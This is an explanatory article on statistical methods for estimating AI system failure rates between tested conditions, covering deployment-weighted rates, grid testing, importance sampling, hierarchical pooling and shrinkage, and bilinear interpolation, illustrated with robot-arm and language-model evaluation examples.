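# Estimating AI failure rates between tested points: can pooling and interpolation replace exhaustive testing?

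## What is estimated when only some inputs are tested

To estimate an AI system's failure rate, evaluators run it on some of the inputs it could meet and infer how it behaves on the rest. Developers do this before releasing a chatbot, and aviation engineers do it before using a neural network to locate the runway. They can rarely test every input, since a chatbot may receive any text and a robot may find its object anywhere on a table. Some evaluators pool results across test conditions, interpolate between tested points, or fit a smooth surface through the results. These methods all rely on the system behaving much the same on untested inputs as on similar tested ones. Whether they can replace exhaustive testing depends partly on what people want to know, because those who ask for "the failure rate" often want different quantities.

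### The failure-probability surface

A language model picks each word partly at random, so it may answer a question well on one occasion and badly on the next. The probability that it fails on input x is written p(x), and the function p over all inputs is the failure-probability surface. The input may be a text prompt or a physical condition, such as the height of a table. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the value at a single query its elicitation probability, and they found many queries where it is above zero but below 1%. If a system always responds the same way to the same input, p(x) is always 0 or 1. Defining p requires a rule for what counts as a failure, and a judge who misapplies the rule distorts the surface.

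The deployment distribution, w(x), is the frequency with which each input occurs in real use. (Software engineers call it the operational profile.) Weighting the surface by it gives the overall failure rate:

R = Σ w(x) p(x)

For continuous conditions, an integral replaces the sum. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) used the integral for a runway detector in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. Their x had two coordinates, the approach angle and the distance to the runway, and their distribution put most of its weight on angles near three degrees.

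R depends on both the system and the mix of tasks its users give it. This is Zhao's central argument in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), which cites GPT-4o's scores of 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. With the same model, a user who sends four tasks of the easier kind for each harder one would see about 84% success, and a user with the opposite mix would see about 62%. A developer with a live product can estimate the input distribution w(x) from its own records. OpenAI did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), using a uniform sample of real traffic to forecast how often a candidate model would misbehave. Other developers have to guess w(x), and any error in the guess carries over into their estimate of R.

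The worst-case failure probability is the highest value of p(x) over the allowed inputs. It doesn't depend on the deployment distribution, so it is relevant when an adversary chooses the input. Jones and colleagues use a related quantity, the highest p(x) among n queries drawn from the distribution. That maximum tends to rise as n grows, so it can look reassuringly low in a small test.

The number of faults found in testing determines neither quantity. Zhao cites a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. He calculates that repairing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

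### A square of conditions

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up an object from a table, and two coordinates, each running from 0 to 1, give the object's position. The conditions then form a unit square. An evaluator places test points at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 along both sides, which makes an 11 by 11 grid of 121 points. The evaluator runs the arm five times at each point, for a total of 605 trials. No trial takes place inside the 100 small squares between the points.

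Now suppose the arm fails every time the object lies within 0.05 of the position (0.35, 0.35), perhaps because a lamp throws glare there, and succeeds everywhere else. The nearest test points are about 0.07 from that centre, so all 605 trials succeed. Despite this record, the overall failure rate is 0.8%, the area of the disc, if objects turn up evenly over the table. The rate is 79% for a user who always works inside the grid square around the disc, and the worst-case failure probability is 100%.

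### Noise at a test point and ignorance between test points

An evaluator with this record has only five trials at each test point and none between the points. If p(x) is 10% at some test point, the chance of seeing no failure there in five trials is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, and the typical error of the estimate is 13 percentage points. More trials reduce this noise, and with 500 the typical error falls to 1.3 percentage points. But running 500 trials at every test point would take 60,500 trials and would still miss the disc of glare, because none of them would fall between the test points.

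A model's answers to the same prompt can vary, so running each prompt once can miss nearly all the prompts that sometimes produce harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested several safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, generated by always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

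Repeating a test on the same input can also reveal almost nothing about other inputs. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read chemical-hazard codes off saved web pages for nine substances, with ten runs per substance. On the seven substances with more than one code, the weakest model failed 30 of 70 runs. It failed all ten runs on three substances and none on the other four. The nine repeat runs on each substance added no information about any other substance. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore put the effective sample size of their 267 valid runs between 9 and 267. When they counted each substance once, the upper end of their range for the best model's failure probability rose from 3.6% to 33.5%.

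A standard identity in statistics, the law of total variance, separates the two contributions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies it to test questions. For a single trial on a randomly drawn question it reads, in terms of the surface,

total variance = variance of p(x) across questions + average of p(x)(1 − p(x)).

With N randomly drawn test points and K trials at each, the variance of the estimated overall rate is the first term divided by N plus the second divided by NK. Raising K shrinks only the second term. Suppose an evaluator draws 121 table positions at random, and the arm always fails at 5% of positions and never elsewhere. The second term is then zero, and the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is 2.0 percentage points however often the evaluator repeats each trial. Someone who ran five trials at each position and treated all 605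 as independent would report 0.9. The gap can be wider in practice. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, cites Miller's finding that standard errors that allow for repeated runs can be more than three times the usual ones.

Wang found that when evaluators compare two models on the same questions, the noise within questions usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several runs makes the comparison considerably more precise.

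Tasks with similar average accuracy can differ in how much results vary within each question and how much they vary between questions. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question and varied more from question to question. The pattern was reversed on questions about logical fallacies. NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population.

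The variance formula requires test points drawn at random, but the evaluator chose the 121 grid positions. The evaluator therefore can't assign probabilities to the error from the gaps between them without assuming something about the surface. The trials at a test point can be used to estimate the noise there, but the size of the error between points depends on that assumption, which the trials may be unable to test.

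### When testing can be exhaustive

In one sense, "exhaustive" testing means running the system on every input in a finite set. This avoids the assumption for that set, and it is practical when testers can list the inputs and each run takes little compute. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took school mathematics problems with blanks for names and numbers, generated about 100,000 versions of each problem, and ran their models on all of them. Answers to the same input could still vary, so they stored between 16 and 40 answers per input, depending on the model. Their results cover only those versions of those problems.

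In the other sense of exhaustive testing, testers run the system in every cell of a full grid, where a cell is a group of inputs reported together, such as one position on the table. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, tested a real robot arm on all 2,331 valid combinations of task, table height, camera viewpoint and object position, with positions set on an 11 by 11 grid. A full grid is feasible only when there are few conditions. Adding a third condition to an 11 by 11 grid, at the same spacing, would raise the number of test points from 121 to 1,331. Even a full grid leaves the inputs between its points untested, which is how the evaluator with 605 successes misses the disc of glare. Exhaustive testing in the stricter sense is impossible for free text or continuous positions.

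### What a 95% interval promises

Evaluators usually attach an interval to a failure rate. If k of n trials fail and p̂ = k/n, a common choice is the Wilson interval, which *CogniLoad* (2025), a benchmark of synthetic reasoning puzzles, uses for its error bars:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With no failures in five trials, the interval runs from 0 to 43%, which is too wide to be very informative.

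The 95% means that if many evaluators repeated the whole experiment with fresh trials, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson formula is approximate, so with few trials the share can differ from 95%. Kim and colleagues checked their 99% intervals this way. They drew 100 separate sets of samples, computed an interval from each, and counted how many contained a reference value from a far larger sample.

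Zhao says the binomial version of this guarantee requires independent draws from the deployment distribution, a fixed system, and an accurate judge. Testing on a grid breaks the first condition. No failures in 605 trials gives an interval from 0 to 0.63%, but the arm fails on 0.79% of positions spread evenly over the table. Another evaluator using the same grid would get the same interval, so none of the intervals would contain the true rate, when about 95% should. The interval is valid for the average failure rate over the 121 test points, but not for the rate over the whole table.

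### Testing the rare cases more often

Random draws from the deployment distribution meet the first of those conditions, but many are needed when failures are rare. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million runs. Importance sampling can reduce that number. The tester draws inputs from another distribution, q(x), that favours inputs thought likely to fail, and multiplies each failure by w(x)/q(x) to correct for the oversampling.

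Suppose 1% of requests to a system contain a table of figures, and the system fails on 20% of those and none of the rest. The overall failure rate is 0.2%. A thousand ordinary requests would include about ten with tables and yield about two failures, so the estimated failure rate would have a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. If the tester makes half of the thousand requests contain tables, about 100 fail. Requests with tables are now 50 times as common as in real use, so each failure counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The 100 failures become 2 in 1,000, which is again 0.2%, but the standard error drops to 0.02 percentage points.

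The saving depends on guessing correctly where the failures are. Each ordinary request in this test carries a weight of 1.98, so one unexpected failure among them would double the estimate. If q(x) is zero somewhere the system can fail, the method misses those failures. Kim and colleagues guard against this by mixing some of the original distribution back into q(x). Their savings over plain random sampling ranged from none to 156-fold and were larger where failures were concentrated on few inputs.

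### Three views of the untested inputs

Evaluators disagree about how to handle untested inputs. Some hold that the failure rate p(x) mostly changes gradually, so they can test a modest number of well-placed points and estimate the rest by pooling, interpolation or a fitted surface.

Others would assume nothing about how the failure rate varies across inputs. They draw tests at random from the deployment distribution and accept an estimate of the overall failure rate, with a margin of error, that doesn't show where the failures occur.

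A third group cares most about the worst-case failure probability, because one input is enough to cause a failure, whether an adversary finds it or it comes up by chance. This group would use the testing budget to search for the inputs where the system fails most often.

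## The case for partial pooling across test conditions

Evaluators pool results across test conditions because a handful of trials gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate at any one of them. Suppose the robot arm drops its object 5% of the time at each of the 121 test points. After five trials at each, about 94 points should show no failures, 25 should show a failure rate of 20%, and two or three should show 40% or more. A map of these raw rates would show trouble spots that don't exist, and a second round of trials would show them in different places. Combining all 605 trials gives a much more stable estimate, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, but it assigns every position the same failure rate even if some are worse.

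Partial pooling keeps a separate estimate for each cell but pulls it towards the value implied by the other cells, more strongly where the cell has few trials. Statisticians call this pull shrinkage. Partial pooling is most useful where trials are expensive. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) point out that a single task can cost hundreds of dollars when the system under test is an AI agent. They designed *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, to work even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

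### Pulling a cell towards the rest

The simplest version treats the cells' true failure rates as draws from a common population. A convenient choice for that population is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density at p is proportional to

p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1).

Its mean is a/(a + b), and the rates cluster more tightly around the mean as a + b grows. If a cell fails k times in n trials, the probability of that result at a given p is proportional to p^k (1 − p)^(n−k). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, and the product is again a beta distribution, Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Its mean is the pooled estimate:

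(a + failures) / (a + b + trials).

The population therefore counts as a + b extra trials, a of them failures. The cell's raw rate gets a weight of n/(n + a + b), and the population mean gets the rest.

If the failure rates of positions in the table follow a Beta(1, 19) distribution, the average position fails 5% of the time, and 95% of positions fail less than 15% of the time. A position with no failures in five trials then has an estimated failure rate of 1/25, or 4%. The estimate is 8% with one failure and 6/25, or 24%, with five.

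If the assumed population is right, the pooled estimates have a typical error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 9.5 for the raw rates. Four-fifths of the variation among the raw rates is noise, so a cell's own result gets a weight of only one fifth. To match the pooled estimates' accuracy with raw rates alone, the evaluator would need 25 trials per cell, or 3,025 in all instead of 605.

Now suppose a lamp shines directly on one test point and the arm always fails there. After five straight failures, the pooled estimate is 24%, while the true rate is 100%. The estimate is also overconfident, because the updated distribution for that position gives only a 0.3% chance that the arm fails there more than half the time. Fewer than one position in 500,000 fails that often in a Beta(1, 19) population, so the model attributes the five failures mostly to bad luck at a somewhat poor position.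 Raising the estimate to 50% would take 18 straight failures, and raising it to 90% would take 170.

The trouble comes from the shape of the population. Beta(0.05, 0.95) also has a mean of 5%, but it puts most positions' failure rates very close to zero and spreads a few as high as 100%. With that population, the estimated failure rate for a position is 0.8% after no failures in five trials and 84% after five failures in five. The estimates therefore depend heavily on how a and b are obtained.

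### Estimating the strength of the pull

Evaluators usually estimate a and b from the test results themselves. If the population is Beta(a, b), the probability that a cell shows k failures in n trials is

C(n, k) B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n, and B is the beta function, a standard integral. The evaluator multiplies these probabilities across all the cells and picks the a and b that make the product largest. When the raw rates vary no more than chance would produce, a + b comes out large and the cells nearly merge. When some cells always fail and others never do, a + b comes out small and each cell stays close to its raw rate.

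The hierarchical logistic model works in a similar way and leaves room for known differences between cells. For cell j,

failures in cell j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j)

log(p_j / (1 − p_j)) = μ + σ z_j,

where each z_j comes from a standard normal distribution. The number μ sets the typical failure rate and σ sets how much the cells differ. At σ = 0 all cells share one rate, and a large σ leaves them almost independent. A Bayesian evaluator gives μ and σ prior distributions too, and computes everything by simulation. Adding a term βx_j, where x_j might be the height of the table, pulls each cell towards the rate that the model predicts at its own height.

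In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) compared beta and logistic populations on simulated test results. The two were about equally accurate, but the simulation algorithm ran into numerical trouble at least 120 times as often with the beta population, so Pilditch's software uses the logistic one.

Statisticians call the logistic version a generalised linear mixed model. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full study behind the NIST announcement, applies such models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, covering graduate-level science, varied reasoning tasks and multilingual knowledge. For accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, the mixed models gave much the same estimates as plain averages, with narrower intervals. NIST acknowledges that they require more assumptions about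 the questions, though the fitted model offers some ways to check them.

With plenty of data in each cell, pooling changes very little. Luettgau and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. They estimated Claude's coding accuracy at 47%, with a 95% interval from 44% to 49%. An ordinary 95% interval would be about as wide. The conventional error bars they contrast with intervals like this are narrower because they show a single standard error.

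The overall accuracy estimate changed much more. A plain average over all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning, where accuracy was 84%. The hierarchical model's estimate was roughly two-thirds, midway between the accuracies for coding and reasoning. Luettgau and colleagues prefer the midpoint, but it is the right overall rate only for a user who asks about the two subjects equally often, and pooling can't determine how often each subject comes up in deployment.

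### What the cells must have in common

Both models treat the cells as exchangeable, meaning that before seeing results, the evaluator has no reason to expect a higher failure rate in one cell than in another. Swapping the cells' labels would not change the evaluator's expectations. Both models also require the population to have roughly the shape they assume.

Exchangeability means that the model ignores where a position lies on the table. A position with two failures in five trials gets an estimate of 12%, whether the arm failed repeatedly or never at neighbouring positions. Every untested position gets the population mean of 5%, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 18%. If the arm succeeds in all 605 trials, as it did when the glare fell between the test points, the fitted population of failure rates shrinks towards zero, and so does the predicted failure rate inside the disc of glare. Using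 location requires a different model, such as a Gaussian process, in which nearby inputs have correlated values.

Pooling that ignores where test points lie can be an advantage when the true rates vary sharply between neighbouring points. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) estimates how often a common statistical test raises a false alarm at 17 different sample sizes, using 500 simulated runs for each. The true rates, which could be computed exactly, rose and fell in a repeating pattern as the sample size grew. Efron and Morris remark that this pattern would frustrate any attempt to smooth the results across neighbouring sizes. Pulling every estimate towards 5%, the rate the test is designed to have, still cut the total squared error from 18.9 to 10.2 (in units of the noise variance).

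Evaluators who know that cells differ can group them accordingly. Pilditch recommends a separate group for each combination of factors likely to affect performance, such as model, task and difficulty, and warns that coarse groups can hide differences within them. But finer groups need more trials, and the obvious labels may not match what is hard for the system. Keller and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each graduate-level science question for the 22 models, and their estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned. Chemistry questions were harder than physics and biology ones.

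A middle course is to pool cells that share an attribute while still letting each cell differ. Fairness researchers developed this approach before the recent wave of language-model evaluations. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, studied a system that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital. They divided a sample of 5,000 admissions by race, age and gender into 32 subgroups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 patients. They then fitted a regression with a term for each race, age band, gender and subgroup, and a penalty that kept the terms small unless the data supported larger ones.

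They then checked the estimates against about 74,000 admissions. The regression was far more accurate than estimating each subgroup's rate separately, especially for small subgroups, but so were two simpler methods that shrank every subgroup towards a common mean. The shared attributes added little accuracy on average, though they helped on the smallest subgroups, where the regression tended to do best.

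### Total error and the worst cell

The theoretical case for shrinkage is stronger than the talk of populations suggests. In 1961 the statisticians James and Stein proved that when someone estimates three or more quantities from equally noisy, normally distributed measurements, shrinking them all towards any fixed guess lowers the expected total squared error. This holds whatever the true values are, and even if the quantities have nothing to do with one another, although the gain is small when they lie far from the guess. Efron and Morris use a version that shrinks towards the average of the measurements:

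estimate = average + (1 − (k − 3)/V) × (measurement − average),

where k is the number of quantities and V is the sum of squared distances from the average, in units of the noise variance.

They tried it on 18 baseball players, using each player's first 45 at-bats in 1970 to predict his batting average for the rest of the season. The formula kept 21% of each player's distance from the group average. Total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the shrunken estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players.

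One of the three exceptions was the best hitter, Roberto Clemente. He started the season at .400, the formula pulled his estimate down to .290, and he hit .346 for the remainder. The theorem concerns the total squared error over all the players, so individual estimates can get much worse. Efron and Morris note that when k quantities are estimated together, the expected squared error for a single one can reach about k/4 times that of the raw measurement. For 121 cells, that would be a factor of about 30.

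The table with one lamp-lit test point shows how a low total error can hide a large error at one position. Suppose the other 120 positions follow Beta(1, 19). The expected total squared error is then about 1.09 for the raw rates and 0.79 for the pooled ones. Pooling has the lower total error even though it reports 24% for a position that always fails, where the raw rate was exactly right. An evaluator who wants estimates that are accurate on average should still pool, but minimising total squared error is the wrong goal for someone trying to find the worst position.

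Efron and Morris suggest capping how far shrinkage can move any estimate. One such cap limits the expected squared error for a single player to 1.52 times that of the raw measurement, compared with 4.60 times under full shrinkage, and keeps 80% of the overall reduction in error. It put Clemente at .351, very close to his later average. But it worsened the largest error in the group, which was for Thurman Munson. He had started at .178 and went on to hit .316. Full shrinkage raised his estimate to .244, while the cap held it at .218. Efron and Morris had expected the cap to help Clemente because they knew his record from earlier years. They could not have told his real skill from Munson's bad luck using the 45 attempts alone.

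Shrinkage can also change which cell looks worst when cells have different numbers of trials. Efron and Morris examined infection rates in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw rate was 29% above expectation, with a standard error of 30 points, and shrinkage cut the figure to 3.5%. The next city was 21% above expectation, with a standard error of only 4 points, and shrinkage cut it only to 19%. An evaluator deciding where to test next might reasonably choose both cities, since the second probably has a high rate and the first city's rate is still very uncertain.

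### How alike are the cells in AI tests?

Luettgau and colleagues ran four language models as agents on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general-purpose assistants, with ten attempts per task for each model and setting, and collected 11,650 results. Most tasks were either always solved or never solved. A statistical model that drew a separate success probability for each task from a beta distribution fitted these results better than one that didn't. When results are this polarised, pooling should be weak, as it is with a Beta(0.05, 0.95) population. An evaluator who assumed a population like Beta(1, 19) would pull the estimates for tasks that are never solved towards an average that describes hardly any task.

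A second line of evidence comes from a forecasting competition in which programs predict how often an AI system will succeed on an unfamiliar benchmark. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, entered a program that does little more than apply the beta-binomial formula. It takes its prior mean m from millions of public test results and gives the prior the same weight as two trials (a + b = 2). After s successes in n trials, where n is at most 31, it predicts (2m + s)/(2 + n). The competition scored each program by the squared gap between its predicted probability and the actual outcome, averaged over several trial budgets. The entry scored 24.6% better than a constant guess of 50%.

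Most of that gain came from the new trials. On 79 pairs of systems and benchmarks used in development, Ergun and colleagues varied a + b, the strength of the pull, and found that 2 worked best of the values they tried. Raising it to 32 increased the error by 14%. Replacing the fitted prior mean with a flat 50% very slightly improved the average score, so a system's record on other benchmarks did little to predict its performance on a new one. Positions on a table may resemble each other more than whole benchmarks do, but an evaluator who sets a + b to 20 should have evidence for it. Ergun and colleagues caution that their formula treats the questions in a benchmark as interchangeable, so it can't identify the hard ones.

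Pooling has done better at estimating how a system would perform over many more runs than the evaluator can carry out. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 98% of the time. It will probably succeed in all five trials, and extrapolating from that raw rate would predict 60 successes in 60 trials, though the true chance of that is about 30%. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fitted beta distributions, or mixtures of up to four of them, to results from 104 model-benchmark pairs. They used five of the 80 recorded trials for each task to predict two measures of repeated success over 60 trials, then compared the predictions with the full record.

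On 3,600 graduate-level science questions, the average error fell from 13.7 percentage points with raw rates to 1.4 with the fitted populations. On two collections of competition mathematics, where each benchmark had only 30 to 53 problems, the error fell from 12.9 to 4.8 and from 14.8 to 6.6. Direct estimates were more accurate once each task had as many trials as the prediction covered. The method assumes that repeated attempts at a task are independent. These results are averages over whole benchmarks, which a well-fitted population can predict accurately without identifying which tasks are unreliable.

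### Stopping early

Some evaluators use pooled estimates to decide when to stop testing. Pilditch's software keeps testing a group of questions until the 97% interval around its average score is narrower than a chosen width, usually five percentage points, or until further runs no longer narrow it. In nine test settings, each planned as about 200 questions with ten runs apiece, this removed between 57% and 97% of the planned runs and changed the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the case with the largest reduction, the software stopped after 54 of 2,000 runs, so at least 146 of the 200 questions were never tested. The results support the average, provided that the questions in a group are exchangeable and come up in random order, but the untested questions could easily include an isolated one on which the system always fails.

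Pilditch's method builds in extra caution for rare successes but not for rare failures. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the software multiplies the interval's width by five before checking whether testing can stop, because even an occasional success can reveal a dangerous capability. It makes no such adjustment for a system that succeeds 99.5% of the time. Anyone using the method to measure rare failures would have to score each failure as the event of interest and change a setting that keeps every question's estimated rate between 0.25% and 99.75%. In one set of simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time. Pilditch also warns that shrinkage can make the intervals too narrow when the true rate is close to 0 or 100%.

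### Keeping a bad cell visible

Defenders of pooling reply that pooled estimates can still reveal bad cells if the population model allows for them. Suppose the evaluator allows that 1% of positions come from a separate group, Beta(19, 1), which fails 95% of the time on average, while the other 99% follow Beta(1, 19). The estimated failure rate for a position with no failures in five trials is still 4%. Five failures in five trials are so much more probable in the bad group that the estimate jumps to 96%. A heavy-tailed population model has a similar effect. If the z_j in the logistic model come from a Student's t distribution, which produces extreme values more often than the normal distribution, a cell with strong evidence of an unusual rate moves much less towards the mean. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, used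 a related device on programming tasks, an extra group of tasks with no chance of success. Adding this group was particularly informative where many success rates were near zero.

This works if the evaluator thinks of the bad group beforehand. The data alone may not justify a separate group. Tironi and colleagues used a standard criterion to choose the number of beta distributions, and it chose a single one in 95% of their fits. The criterion penalizes every added parameter. If one position on the table fails five times in five and the other 120 look like draws from Beta(1, 19), adding a second distribution improves the log-likelihood by about 5 units, but the criterion requires more than 7. The evaluator would then fit one population, and the bad position's estimated failure rate would shrink toward the overall mean with the rest.

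A simpler safeguard is to print the raw counts beside the pooled rates. A reader who sees "5 failures in 5 trials, pooled estimate 24%" knows that something is odd. Under Beta(1, 19), a given position should produce five failures in five trials only about once in 42,500 times, so even one such result among 121 positions is a reason to doubt the assumed population distribution. The raw counts also show where to run more trials. Five more at that position would add less than 1% to the original number of trials and would settle the matter, because all five will fail if the lamp is to blame, while the pooled model gives that outcome a 0.2% chance.

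## The case for linear and bilinear interpolation between grid points

The pooling formulas give every untested position on the table the same failure rate, regardless of the results at nearby test points. Interpolation instead estimates the rate at a position from the rates at the nearest test points, giving closer points more weight.

Take two neighbouring test points a distance h apart along one coordinate, with failure rates p₀ and p₁. At a position a fraction s of the way from the first to the second, linear interpolation gives

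p̂ = (1 − s) p₀ + s p₁.

Liao and colleagues tested their robot arm with the table 1, 2 and 3 inches above its platform. An evaluator could estimate performance at 1.5 inches by averaging the results at 1 and 2 inches.

Bilinear interpolation extends this to a grid square. It interpolates along the bottom edge and along the top edge, then between those two results. If s is the fraction of the way across and t the fraction of the way up,

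p̂ = (1 − s)(1 − t) p₀₀ + s(1 − t) p₁₀ + (1 − s)t p₀₁ + st p₁₁,

where p₁₀ is the rate at the bottom right corner, p₀₁ the rate at the top left, and so on. The four weights are never negative and always add up to 1.

Suppose the arm succeeds in all five trials at three corners of a square and fails all five at the top right. The observed failure rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the formula reduces to st. The estimated failure rate is 25% at the centre and 50% halfway along either edge that meets the failing corner.

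### Why evaluators might prefer it

Anyone can check that 25% by hand from four numbers. Once the grid is fixed, the method has nothing to tune, so two evaluators with the same results will draw the same map. The surface passes through the measured rates, has no jumps where grid squares meet, and stays between 0 and 1.

More flexible curves can fall outside the range of the tested rates. A parabola through three evenly spaced rates of 0, 0 and 100% dips to −12.5% between the first two. Curved pieces can still be more accurate for quantities known to vary smoothly. *B-Splines on Sparse Grids for Uncertainty Quantification* (Rehme, 2021) uses them in place of slow computer simulations, including one of a tsunami.

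The overall failure rate is also easy to estimate. If objects are equally likely to appear anywhere on the table, the estimate is the average of the interpolated surface, which is a weighted sum of the 121 measured rates. Each of the 81 interior test points counts for 1%, each of the 36 along the edges for 0.5%, and each of the four corners for 0.25%, because points at the border represent less of the table.

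ACAS X, developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, warns pilots of possible collisions and advises them to climb or descend. This safety-critical system uses multilinear interpolation, which is the same formula in more dimensions. An early study of the approach, *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010), computed expected future penalties at 2.14 million grid points, with a penalty of 1 for a conflict and 0.1 for an alert. Each grid point combined a relative altitude, a time to closest approach, two vertical speeds and the status of any advice already given. Multilinear interpolation worked particularly well for estimating the penalties between grid points.

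*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) examines the version of ACAS X for airliners. That version has two tables, with about 699,000 and 38 million points, and interpolates between those points in flight. The version for drones uses the nearest grid point instead, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026).

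This precedent gives only limited support to interpolating failure rates. The ACAS X tables hold computed scores for possible actions, which don't have the noise of rates measured in a handful of trials. ACAS X also uses the interpolated scores to choose its actions, whereas an interpolated failure rate is an estimate of how a system behaves. Its developers tested how well ACAS X performs by running it on radar recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters and on simulated ones, as Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) describe in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. Jeannin and colleagues compared the advice at the grid points with regions they had proved safe, and found some points where following the advice could lead to a near collision.

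### Noisy corners, and pooling before interpolating

Noise in the corner rates carries over to the interpolated rate. If the true rate is 5% at all four corners, the raw rate from five trials at each has a standard error of 9.7 percentage points. The estimate at the centre averages these four independent results, which halves the standard error to 4.9 points. Error bars based on noise alone would therefore be narrowest at the centre, the position farthest from any trial, where the evaluator knows least about the surface.

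A single unlucky failure at an interior test point raises its raw rate to 20%, and interpolation spreads this over the four surrounding squares. Pooling first would shrink such false trouble spots. Under the Beta(1, 19) population used earlier, corners with no failures in five trials move up to 4%, and a corner with five failures moves down to 24%. The estimate at the centre of the square with one failing corner is then

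(4% + 4% + 4% + 24%) / 4 = 9%.

Pooling and interpolation both smooth the results. Pooling keeps one fifth of a corner's distance from the population mean, and interpolation gives each corner a quarter of the weight at the centre, so each corner's result has a weight of only one twentieth in the centre estimate. Changing one corner from five successes to five failures raises that estimate by just 5 points, from 4% to 9%. Without pooling, the estimate after the change would be 25%. Interpolating first and pooling afterwards gives the same answer when every test point has the same number of trials.

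If the arm fails because a lamp throws glare over everything within 0.08 of that corner, the centre of the square is in the glare too, and the true failure rate there is 100%. On ordinary squares, pooling before interpolating improves the estimate. For example, if the true failure rate is 5% and all 20 corner trials happen to succeed, raw interpolation gives 0% and the pooled version gives 4%.

### Probabilities or log-odds

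An evaluator can also interpolate the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and convert the result back to a probability. With pooled failure rates of 4%, 4%, 4% and 24% at the corners, this gives 6.5% at the centre, compared with 9% from interpolating the probabilities directly. When every corner is below 50%, the log-odds estimate is never higher, so interpolating probabilities is the more cautious choice for rare failures.

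Interpolating log-odds is better than interpolating probabilities if each step towards a hazard multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor. The failure rate midway between test points with rates of 1% and 50% would then be 9%, while interpolating probabilities gives 25.5%.

However, the log-odds of 0 and 100% are infinite, so the method can't handle the raw rates of 0, 0, 0 and 100%. One fix is to add a small number to the counts of failures and successes at every corner. Adding 0.5 gives 23% at the centre, and adding 0.05 gives 9%. Interpolation on the log-odds scale therefore requires choosing this number, and the estimate depends heavily on the choice.

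### How large the error can be

If the surface bends gently, the interpolation error has a provable limit. In one coordinate, suppose the second derivative of p (the rate at which its slope changes) stays between −M and M. Let e be the gap between p and the straight line joining its values at two test points, and u the distance from the first point.

Like e, the parabola (M/2)u(h − u) is zero at both test points. Subtracting the parabola from e leaves a function whose second derivative is p″ + M, which is never negative. A function that never curves downward and is zero at both ends can't be positive in between, so e never rises above the parabola. By the same argument applied to −e, e never falls below the parabola's mirror image. The parabola is highest at the midpoint, where it equals Mh²/8, so the error is at most Mh²/8.

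For a grid square, first imagine interpolating vertically between the true rates on the bottom and top edges. The error is at most h²/8 times M_y, the largest size of the second derivative in the vertical direction. Bilinear interpolation replaces those two true rates with horizontal interpolations, each wrong by at most h²/8 times M_x, the corresponding limit in the horizontal direction. A weighted average of the two can't be wrong by more than that. Adding the two errors gives

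|p − p̂| ≤ (h²/8)(M_x + M_y).

Suppose the failure rate is 2(x − 0.5)² + 2(y − 0.5)², which rises from zero in the middle of the table to 100% at its corners. Both second derivatives equal 4, so with a grid spacing of h = 0.1 the interpolation error is at most 1 percentage point, and it reaches that maximum at the centre of every grid square. Halving the spacing cuts the maximum error to 0.25 percentage points but requires 441 test points instead of 121.

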